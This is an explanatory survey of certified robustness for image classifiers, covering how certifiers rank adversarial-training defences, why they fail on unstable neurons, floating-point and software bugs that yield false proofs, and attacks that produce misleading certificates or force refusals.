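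From the start, researchers wanted to use certifiers to judge competing defences. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, hoped that certificates could end the arms race between attackers and defenders. They trained a network with one hidden layer and proved that no attack at radius 0.1 could raise its error on the MNIST test images above 35%. Carlini and colleagues wanted a measure of a defence that did not depend on the choice of attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, argued that tests with attacks alone cannot guarantee that a defence has made a network more robust.

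The proofs apply to the certifier's model of the network, and the experiments in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) showed that this model can differ from the network as a computer runs it. Even flawless proofs would not make the ranking fair, because a certified score depends both on how robust a network is and on how easily the certifier can prove that robustness, and some training methods make proofs much easier than others.

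### Early comparisons of defences

Gehr and colleagues used their certifier AI2 to compare three defences on one convolutional MNIST network. They proposed measuring a defence by the average size of the region around a test image in which the network's classification stays the same. The first defence trained the network against attacks on itself made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. The second added FGSM attacks on other networks, and the third was PGD training.

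FGSM computes a direction ρ from the network's gradient and moves the image x along it by a step ε. Gehr and colleagues therefore certified the line of all images that the attack could produce with steps up to δ:

{ x + ερ : 0 ≤ ε ≤ δ }

The largest δ found at which AI2 could still prove robustness, averaged over 20 random images, was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for the two networks with single-step defences, and 0.209 for the PGD-trained network. The PGD-trained network had the largest δ on all 20 images.

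This was a much narrower test than certifying every change within a radius. The line follows one direction in a space of 784 dimensions, so the proofs cover FGSM but not PGD, which can change direction at every step. The direction also depends on the network's gradient, so the four networks were tested along different lines. A low bound shows that AI2's proof failed there, but there may be no adversarial example just beyond it. One network is certain to rank above another only if an attack fools the second within the range that the certifier has proved safe for the first. Gehr and colleagues reported one such case, an image of a zero. The undefended network classified it as a nine after an FGSM step of 0.3, while AI2 proved that no FGSM step up to 0.3 could fool the PGD-trained network.

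Carlini and colleagues avoided loose bounds by using Reluplex, which is complete. They trained their small MNIST network twice, once normally and once with PGD, and measured the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. For each of ten images, they targeted each of the nine wrong labels, which made 90 instances per network. An attack found an initial adversarial example for each instance. They then used Reluplex to repeatedly halve the range of possible distances to the nearest one, until the range was narrower than 0.001.

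The search finished for both networks on 35 instances. On these, PGD training raised the average L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although in seven instances the distance fell, by 12.8% on average. The average distance found by the attack alone rose similarly, from 0.042 to 0.18. The proofs therefore confirmed that PGD training had made the network harder to fool in general, not just harder for that attack to fool.

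Those 35 instances were not randomly selected. Reluplex finished on 81 of the 90 instances for the PGD-trained network but on only 38 for the ordinary one. If each unfinished search is counted at the distance of the nearest adversarial example found before time ran out, the average distance over all 90 instances is 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the PGD-trained one, a factor of 3.3. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the PGD-trained network was easier to analyse. Larger PGD-trained networks are often much harder to certify than networks of that size trained for certification.

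They also defended using such a small network. A defence that fails on large networks will probably fail on a small one too, where a complete certifier can expose the failure. Success on a small network doesn't guarantee success on a large one, but it is some evidence that the defence works.

### What exact verification found

Tjeng and colleagues made exact comparisons possible on larger networks with a certifier that uses mixed-integer programming (MIP). To keep the number of on-or-off variables low, it first computes quick interval bounds for every neuron and solves a linear program only where those bounds don't determine a neuron's sign. It also drops every wrong label whose logit provably cannot be the highest. The certifier ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. For two MNIST networks, it found either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for each of the 10,000 test images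 in about ten hours on eight processor cores.

This gave the true robust accuracy of those networks, which the researchers could compare with accuracy under PGD. The next table shows both accuracies for a small convolutional network trained on a certifier's bounds, with a separate copy for each radius.

| L∞ radius on MNIST | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Difference (percentage points) |
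|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

At radius 0.4, PGD found no adversarial example for 976 images that had one. It was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the allowed region, probably because few starting points then lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't. Stronger attacks might have found some of the examples PGD missed, but only a complete certifier could show how many there were.

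The certifier could not rank one pair of networks in the same study. Both have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, and both were trained for radius 0.1, one on a certifier's bounds and the other with PGD. Their accuracies under PGD attack were almost identical, at 95.89% and 95.90%. The certifier settled every image for the network trained on bounds, giving a robust accuracy of 95.62%. It ran out of time on some images for the PGD-trained network, so it could show only that the true robust accuracy lies between 92.79% and 95.79%. The network trained on bounds therefore has a certified accuracy almost three percentage points higher, but the PGD-trained network could be slightly more robust.

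### Why certifiers fail on adversarially trained networks

The gap is far wider on the larger CNN7 networks. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with PGD and with EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, on each of the five usual combinations of dataset and radius. Most of these networks had high accuracy under attack, but MN-BaB, a certifier that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints, certified none of the first ten images for any of them within 1,000 seconds per image.

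| Dataset and radius | PGD: clean accuracy | PGD: accuracy under attack | EDAC: clean accuracy | EDAC: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.58% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 99.51% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 46.79% | 33.16% |

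Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero, an estimate based on only ten images. If MN-BaB could certify a quarter of all test images, it would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time. Testing many more would have been slow, since 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each take 116 days on one machine. The difficulty extends beyond this benchmark. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also starts from the observation that certifiers cannot handle adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

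The main reason is the number of unstable neurons, since each one loosens the bounds and adds another split for branch and bound. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

Adversarial training does not stop a neuron from switching on and off between the points that the attack tests, as long as the final answer stays correct. In the pair of MNIST networks that the certifier could not rank, the one trained on bounds had an average of 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image, and the PGD-trained one had 546. The certifier could also rule out in advance only about three of the nine wrong labels for the PGD-trained network, compared with between six and seven for the other. It took 136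 seconds per image for the PGD-trained network and 3.5 seconds for the other.

Mao and colleagues checked the explanation without a certifier's bounds by applying 50 random changes to each image and counting the neurons that switched. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share of neurons that switched was about three times as high in the EDAC network as in one trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). Random sampling can miss a neuron that switches, so these counts are lower bounds. Both networks had far fewer unstable neurons than one with ordinary training, so adversarial training does make neurons more stable, though not enough for the certifier.

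*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for changes to a few randomly chosen pixels. The experiments tested whether one general proof at a hidden layer, called a template, could save work by covering several verification tasks. Sharing a proof was generally harder on ordinary and PGD-trained networks than on networks trained for certification. A template wide enough to cover all the tasks would have to include many unstable neurons, so the certifier would be unlikely to prove it.

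Xiao and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training. They first trained a small convolutional MNIST network with PGD at radius 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues' certifier, allowed an hour per image, proved the network robust on only 19 of 100 images. The average search took 2,970 of the 3,600 seconds allowed, so most of the failures must have been timeouts rather than counterexamples.

They then added an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the network's weights, which drives many of them towards zero. After training, they also deleted every weight smaller than 0.001. The certifier had fewer variables and now proved robustness on 89.13% of the test images, with a time limit of only two minutes per image. Clean accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%. Removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off raised the share proved robust to 91.58%.

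The last step was a penalty on instability itself. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, Xiao and colleagues added this term to the loss:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and their product is positive, so the term is negative. For l = 1 and u = 3 it is close to −1. If the range extends well past zero on both sides, as with l = −2 and u = 2, the term is close to +1. Training can lower the loss by moving the range away from zero or by narrowing it. With a strong penalty, an MNIST network had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without it, and the certifier was 65 times faster. Clean accuracy was one percentage point lower. A milder penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point.

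### Higher scores without more robustness

These experiments also show that certified accuracy can rise when robustness does not. The table compares networks with and without the stability penalty. All of them used PGD training and the L1 penalty, and had small weights and unneeded ReLUs removed. The certifier had two minutes per image.

| Dataset and radius | Stability penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
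|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | no | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty almost tripled certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images and under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher certified accuracy mainly to faster verification, which let the certifier finish far more proofs before the time limit. The true robust accuracy of the network trained without the penalty may be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%, so it could easily be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

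On MNIST at 0.1, the penalty looks like a real gain because the certifier can prove robustness for an additional 2.75% of the test images. This makes the second network the better choice for a user who needs guarantees. But accuracy under PGD barely changed, so the second network may be no more robust than the first, and these figures don't show which training method resists attacks better.

The same effect can occur in larger networks. Xiao and colleagues also trained a bigger network with the stability penalty at radius 0.3 on MNIST. Its accuracy under PGD was 93.25%, slightly higher than the smaller network's 92.05%, but its certified accuracy was 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. The certifier was slower on the bigger network, and they ran it on only the first 1,000 images.

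Tjeng and colleagues took a network that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had trained with certificates and raised its certified accuracy from 69.19% to 81.74% without further training. They set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, then rescaled the rest to keep the total size of the weights the same. The share of images on which the certifier found no adversarial example fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. The certifier ran out of time on 16% of the images for the original network but on only 3% for the sparser one.

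### How the ranking depends on the certifier

Two certifiers had also produced different scores for that network before anyone changed its weights. Its developers' certifier certified 65.23% of the images and the MIP certifier 69.19%, but the developers' certifier succeeded on 372 images where the MIP certifier ran out of time. A sound proof counts whichever program finds it, so the two together certify about 72.9%.

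The choice of certifier can also reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues scored six CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 with three certifiers: one that uses only interval bounds; CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds for the final output; and MN-BaB. The networks differ in how much their training relied on interval bounds. IBP training uses only these bounds, while MTL-IBP gives most of the weight to attacks.

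| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |

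The interval certifier ranks the six networks in exactly the opposite order to MN-BaB. Its proofs are all valid, but it fails to certify nearly all the images on which the MTL-IBP network is robust, because the network's training did not keep the interval bounds tight enough.

Li and colleagues found that each kind of certifier gives better results on networks with particular properties, and that a network trained for one kind often scores poorly with another. Branch and bound works best on networks whose linear bounds are tight. Certifiers that bound how fast a network's output can change succeed only where they can prove that this rate is small. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training directly encourages such properties, so networks trained in these ways are at a disadvantage. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete certifier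 they tested proved less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A network that was robust at radius 0.1 would therefore have received a certificate only up to about 0.05.

A tighter certifier can reduce this bias. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, noted that earlier relaxations were loose on networks that had not been trained against them. Their relaxation uses semidefinite programming, which is related to linear programming but is more powerful and needs more computation. It gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. However, Li and colleagues later found that semidefinite methods usually took too long to be practical.

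Strong certifiers agree closely on networks that suit them. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with another branch-and-bound certifier, OVAL, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both certified 6,436 of the 10,000 test images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. This agreement supports comparisons among networks trained for certification. The two certifiers could still share a bias against adversarially trained networks, because both rely on similar bounds and have to split unstable neurons.

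### Comparing intervals

A fairer comparison uses a certifier and an attack together, and gives each network an interval from its certified accuracy to its accuracy under attack. Network A is provably more robust than network B on a test set if

certified accuracy of A > accuracy under attack of B

If the intervals overlap, the evidence does not prove which network is more robust. The rule remains valid if the certifier gives tighter bounds for one network than for the other, because a looser bound only widens the interval, which still contains the true value.

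On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this settles the comparison between SABR and IBP. The SABR network's interval is 63.61% to 65.56% and the IBP network's is 55.99% to 56.10%, so SABR is ahead by at least 7.5 percentage points. The difference is also far too large to be explained by variation between training runs, since over three runs of each method, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points for SABR and 0.68 for IBP.

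MTL-IBP and PGD training cannot be ranked this way because their intervals overlap. The MTL-IBP network's robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%, and the PGD-trained network's is between about 0 and 72.41%. To prove that the PGD-trained network is more robust, a certifier would have to certify it on more than 67.69% of the images. To prove that it is less robust, an attack would have to fool it on at least another 8% of the images, bringing its accuracy below 64.41%.

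It is reasonable to guess that the true figure in the wide interval is much nearer to 72% than to zero. PGD training has held up well against new attacks, and Carlini and colleagues' proofs confirmed its benefit on a small network. The low end reflects what the certifier can do in 1,000 seconds, and there is no evidence that the network fails on the remaining images. However, the exact results on MNIST included a network for which PGD missed almost ten percentage points of error, and a gap that size would be more than enough to change the order here.

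A defence can have higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than another, yet lower true robust accuracy. MTL-IBP leads SABR on both measures, but their intervals between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap from 64.41% to 65.56%, so SABR could have the higher true robust accuracy.

The method can sometimes rank an adversarially trained network that has no certificates. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues' TAPS network had a certified accuracy of 93.95%, and attacks reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 93.83%. The TAPS network is therefore provably more robust on that test set, by at least 12 images in 10,000. This is very weak evidence about which training method is better, because TAPS's certified accuracy varied by about as much between training runs. The EDAC network, with 95.02% accuracy under attack, could be more robust than either.

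Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the others with a combination of PGD and MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples. Any successful attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, so using different attacks does not affect the proved orderings. However, small differences in accuracy under attack between the two groups may partly reflect the choice of attacks. Mao and colleagues judged the two sets of attacks to be similar in strength, with the second slightly stronger on networks trained for certification.

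### Defences that a standard certifier cannot take

All the defences in these comparisons change how developers train or simplify a network, so the result is still an ordinary network that gives one fixed answer per image. Many other defences process the image before it reaches the network, run a second program alongside the network, or make its answer random. A standard certifier cannot test these defences as they are.

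Tjeng and colleagues' certifier accepts only piecewise-linear networks, whose outputs consist of flat pieces joined together. This includes convolutions, ReLUs, average pooling and max pooling, the skip connections in residual networks, and batch normalisation once training is over. It is sometimes possible to rewrite an operation in a form that a certifier supports. The original Reluplex handled only ReLUs, but Carlini and colleagues showed that it could also handle a maximum, since

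max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

An input filter, which cleans or re-encodes the image before classification, has to be tested as part of the network. If the certifier examines only the network behind the filter, its certificate covers changes to the filtered image, but the attacker changes the original. The output of thermometer encoding jumps from level to level, so a certifier built for continuous piecewise-linear layers would need a new relaxation or an exact encoding of those jumps.

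A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can refuse to answer. The usual certificate requires the correct class to win for every allowed change, so it treats a refused input as a failure if the classifier alone would have got it wrong. Suppose the detector computes a score d and refuses whenever d is positive. The system is then safe at x if every allowed x′ either has a positive margin or triggers a refusal, which means

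min over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of max(margin(x′), d(x′)) > 0

A certifier could use the formula for the maximum to check this if the detector were a piecewise-linear network. The score would also need to require that the system accept the unchanged image, because otherwise a detector that refused every input would get a perfect score.

Randomised defences are harder to certify. A network that randomly resizes each image may give different answers to the same input, so a proof about one random choice does not cover the next. Randomised smoothing avoids this by defining the answer as the class the network would choose most often if random noise were added to the image. Its certifier estimates the class frequencies from many noisy copies and gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Li and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers separately from the rest, because a probabilistic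 certificate means something different from a deterministic one.

Mao and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 with that of their MTL-IBP network. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best smoothed classifier they listed reached 51.98% and MTL-IBP reached 64.41%. At 8/255, the figures were 14.57% and 35.41%. Each score came from a certifier designed for that type of classifier. Swapping the certifiers would not have been fairer, because networks trained for smoothing often have many unstable neurons and networks trained on bounds often classify noisy inputs poorly.

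## When a certificate is wrong or misleading

The comparisons of defences so far assumed that every certificate is true and that people read it correctly, but either assumption can fail. Rounding errors or a bug can make a certifier issue a false proof, and certificates for smoothed classifiers can be wrong by chance, with a small probability fixed in advance. A certificate can also be true but misleading, for example when it covers the region around an image that an attacker has already altered. Even a certifier that makes no mistakes can do harm if an attacker can make it refuse to certify.

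### Rounding errors

Most certifiers prove statements about a network whose weights and neuron values are real numbers. The network that actually runs uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds after almost every operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It cannot represent 2^24 + 1, or 16,777,217, and rounds it to 2^24. Suppose a network computes its margin as

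y = (2^24 + 1 − 2^24) − 0.5

The exact margin is 0.5, so a proof of robustness would be correct for the real-number network. Evaluating from left to right in single precision gives 0 for the bracket and −0.5 for the margin, so the network as run gives the wrong answer. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives a margin of 0.5 again.

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny and matter only when the smallest margin in the region is almost zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such cases using the complete MIP certifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They took 32 certified images from MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and 32 from CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. They dimmed each image until the certifier could only just prove robustness, then used the certifier to find the point in the allowed region with the smallest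 margin. From there they made tiny random changes, keeping those that lowered the margin computed by running the network.

Jia and Rinard tried this with five standard ways of computing convolutions, which round differently, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. They had moved every image to the edge of what the certifier could prove, so these figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary certificates. The incomplete certifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. This margin no longer protected it when they chose the weights themselves and built a network about which CROWN's proof was false.

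Someone who supplies a network can exploit rounding much further. *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrates this with backdoors in an MNIST network that use sums like the one above as switches. One backdoored network had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. The accuracy of another depended on the order of additions, which depends on the hardware and software. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

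All eight certifiers tested caught that order-dependent backdoor but missed one that depended on precision. They also missed a harder order-dependent backdoor, although none of the environments tested activated it. The eight included MN-BaB and the MIP certifier, which supplied many of the scores in the comparisons of defences.

### Bugs in certifiers

Ordinary programming errors can do as much damage as rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several flaws in the certifier published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. That certifier computes a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin can change by at most L times the size of the input change. It certifies an input if the margin exceeds Lε.

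The code added a small constant to the length of a vector to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were very small, this constant outweighed the true length and made L far too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel out, so the network stayed as easy to fool as before, but the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks produced adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the certifier had certified every one of those images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.18%.

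A separate bug made the same program certify, at every radius, any input whose logits were all equal, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes.

Attacks expose a false certificate only if they find a counterexample. In the 2023 VNN-COMP competition, the certifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers on which no participant had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built test networks for *SoundnessBench* with known counterexamples that attacks would miss.

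They chose a random point near the edge of each allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin, because a large one would have made the point easier to find. They also used adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere in the region. They kept a planted counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found it. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every proof was false.

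Three of the four certifiers tested issued false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both relied on a software library that computed bounds as if neighbouring windows never overlapped, so when windows did overlap, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified 29 cases with planted counterexamples, in networks with transformer layers or the smooth activation function tanh. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to an external solver but did not find the cause.

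None of the certifiers issued a false proof on the plain ReLU networks, which are closest to those used in most comparisons of defences. The benchmark can reveal bugs but cannot show that a certifier has none. Kaulen and colleagues report that VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of it in which every task had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was evidence of a bug.

### How VNN-COMP 2026 handled errors

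VNN-COMP 2026 deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the tool was right more than 93.75% of the time. If two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a counterexample had to produce it. A false proof could therefore go unpenalised if nobody found a counterexample, which was still a risk on the vision-transformer benchmark from 2023.

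The organisers also changed how they checked counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, to make up for rounding. But a network may have no adversarial example within the radius and still have one just beyond it, so one tool could prove robustness while another submitted a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

In 2026, the input a tool submitted as a counterexample had to satisfy the original limits with no tolerance. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and checked the output. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers could not use its answer to penalise another tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the reference program also rounds.

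The count of incorrect results in the main track includes missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2. CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each, and the other five tools had none.

### Outward rounding and checkable proofs

A certifier can protect its own calculations by outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact value. DeepZ and DeepPoly work this way. If the certifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the running network, the interval also contains the value that the network computes. With a different order, it may not. In single precision, from left to right,

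1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 = 2

A certificate can be wrong if the certifier adds numbers in a different order from the computer that runs the network. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in single precision. A certifier that adds from left to right makes no rounding errors, so even with outward rounding its interval contains only 2. A computer that starts with 2^24 and then adds each 1 separately rounds away both ones and gets 0, which is outside the interval. On hardware that adds numbers in an unpredictable order, a certifier would have to cover every possible result.

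Jia and Rinard point out that the error of an unsound certifier has no guaranteed limit, so certifying a slightly larger radius than necessary doesn't solve the problem. They suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. The exact result of a layer is then also a multiple of a known step. If the rounding error is always less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any hardware. However, this requires a different kind of network, and there is much less research on training such networks.

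Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of robustness usually comes without evidence. A proof-producing certifier records its reasoning so that a smaller, separate program can check it, which can expose bugs in the certifier. For Network A, whose margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the record could contain the split at x = 0 and the fact that, on each half, one ReLU is 0 and the other is at most 1. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the region and that 1.5 − 1 is positive, without repeating the search. If the checker also treats the network's values as real numbers, it will still miss errors from rounding in the running network.

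Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing proofs are tied to particular certifiers. The VNN-COMP organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues verified the certifier's own code. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that a program meets its specification. Under the specification, the program may return "certified" only if no change to the input within the radius alters the network's answer.

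Two design choices made this possible. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic doesn't round. The earlier method of estimating L approaches the true value of each layer's contribution from below and can stop too low, so the program uses a method that approaches it from above.

The verified program's certified accuracy was only slightly lower than the earlier certifier's on the same networks, by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Computing L took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but this has to be done only once per network.

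The specification still describes a network that computes with real numbers, a gap that Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. L usually overestimates how fast the margin can change, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed on the same three networks that this overestimate is not enough to cover rounding errors. Counterexamples existed for all three, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images refuted none of the certificates for test images.

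Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In single precision, the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

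Murray's own certifier closes much of this gap by subtracting an allowance for rounding. It certifies an input x only if, for every wrong class,

computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the region. The bounds hold for any order of additions within a sum. In the example with two ones, they allow an error of about 8 around the exact value of 2, so they cover the result 0.

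The allowance lowers certified accuracy, as the table shows. The last column uses extra measurements from running the network in double precision, which tighten both bounds.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | With rounding allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
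| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The bounds assume the worst case at every layer and grow with the size of the input, which on CIFAR-10 is large compared with the radius. The large drop on CIFAR-10 therefore does not mean that rounding breaks the network on those images. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing at the usual radii for the altered networks.

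Murray checked the certifier's theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks and standard floating-point operations, and it certifies nothing in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits. Many leading certifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, do not account for rounding.

### True certificates for wrong answers

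A certificate covers the region around the input that the certifier receives. If an attacker has already changed the image by more than the radius, the certificate covers the region around the changed image, where the label may be wrong. In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this by altering images well beyond the certified radius in ways that still looked natural to people. The classifiers mislabelled these images, and the certifiers issued strong certificates for them.

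A wrong answer can have almost as large a certified radius as a correct one. The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.2 classifies the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) correctly, with a certified L∞ radius of 0.257. An attacker who changes the input to (0.1, 0.8, 0) lowers the score from 0.9 to −0.8. The answer is now wrong, but its certified radius is 0.8 / 3.5, or about 0.229.

Both certificates are true. Two inputs with different answers can both be certified only if their certified regions don't overlap, so the distance between them must be at least the sum of the two radii. An attacker limited to changes within the original radius could not have produced the second input, so the attack doesn't refute any theorem. But it shows that the usual threat model leaves out some changes that people would hardly notice.

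A certificate shows only that a change within the radius could not have altered the answer, not that the image is genuine. Lorenz and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe certification during use as a guarantee that an attacker has not manipulated the input. A system that accepts certified inputs and sends the rest to a person for review would let through the images that Ghiasi and colleagues made.

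### Attacks that cause refusals

A system that relies on certified answers can also fail because the certifier refuses too often. When the certifier cannot certify an answer, the system has to use a fallback, such as a human operator or a slower program. An attacker who causes many refusals can overload the fallback without producing any false certificates or wrong answers.

Causing a refusal can take a much smaller change to the input than causing an error. The linear classifier can be certified at a radius of 0.2 only if its score exceeds 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The original score is 0.9, and moving each pixel by 0.06 in the most harmful direction lowers it to 0.69. The answer is still correct, but the certifier rightly refuses to certify it. Changing the answer would take a move of more than 0.257 per pixel.

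Lorenz and colleagues studied a stronger attack that uses a backdoor. The attacker either supplies a trained network or adds a few harmful examples to someone else's training data. The network then behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. The trigger makes the certifier fail to prove robustness, whether or not the network's answer is correct. Poisoning 1% of the training data lowered the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points. Existing backdoor defences, which the researchers adapted to this attack, had little or no effect.

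Certifying a test set in advance does not reveal the problem, because the test images lack the attacker's trigger. Certifying each input during use prevents false confidence, but it also lets the attacker cause refusals. The harm from a refusal depends on the fallback. It is less serious for a spam filter, which can hold a message for later, than for a car that has to recognise an obstacle immediately.

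### Effects on comparisons of defences

False proofs undermine a comparison most directly, because certified accuracy is then no longer a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A defence can win with wrong proofs, as the 98.42% score for an easily fooled MNIST network shows. Bugs can also favour one type of network, such as those with average pooling. Agreement between two certifiers is weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code. Attacking every certified input also helps, since one success within the certified radius exposes a false proof. However, the planted counterexamples show how much attacks can miss.

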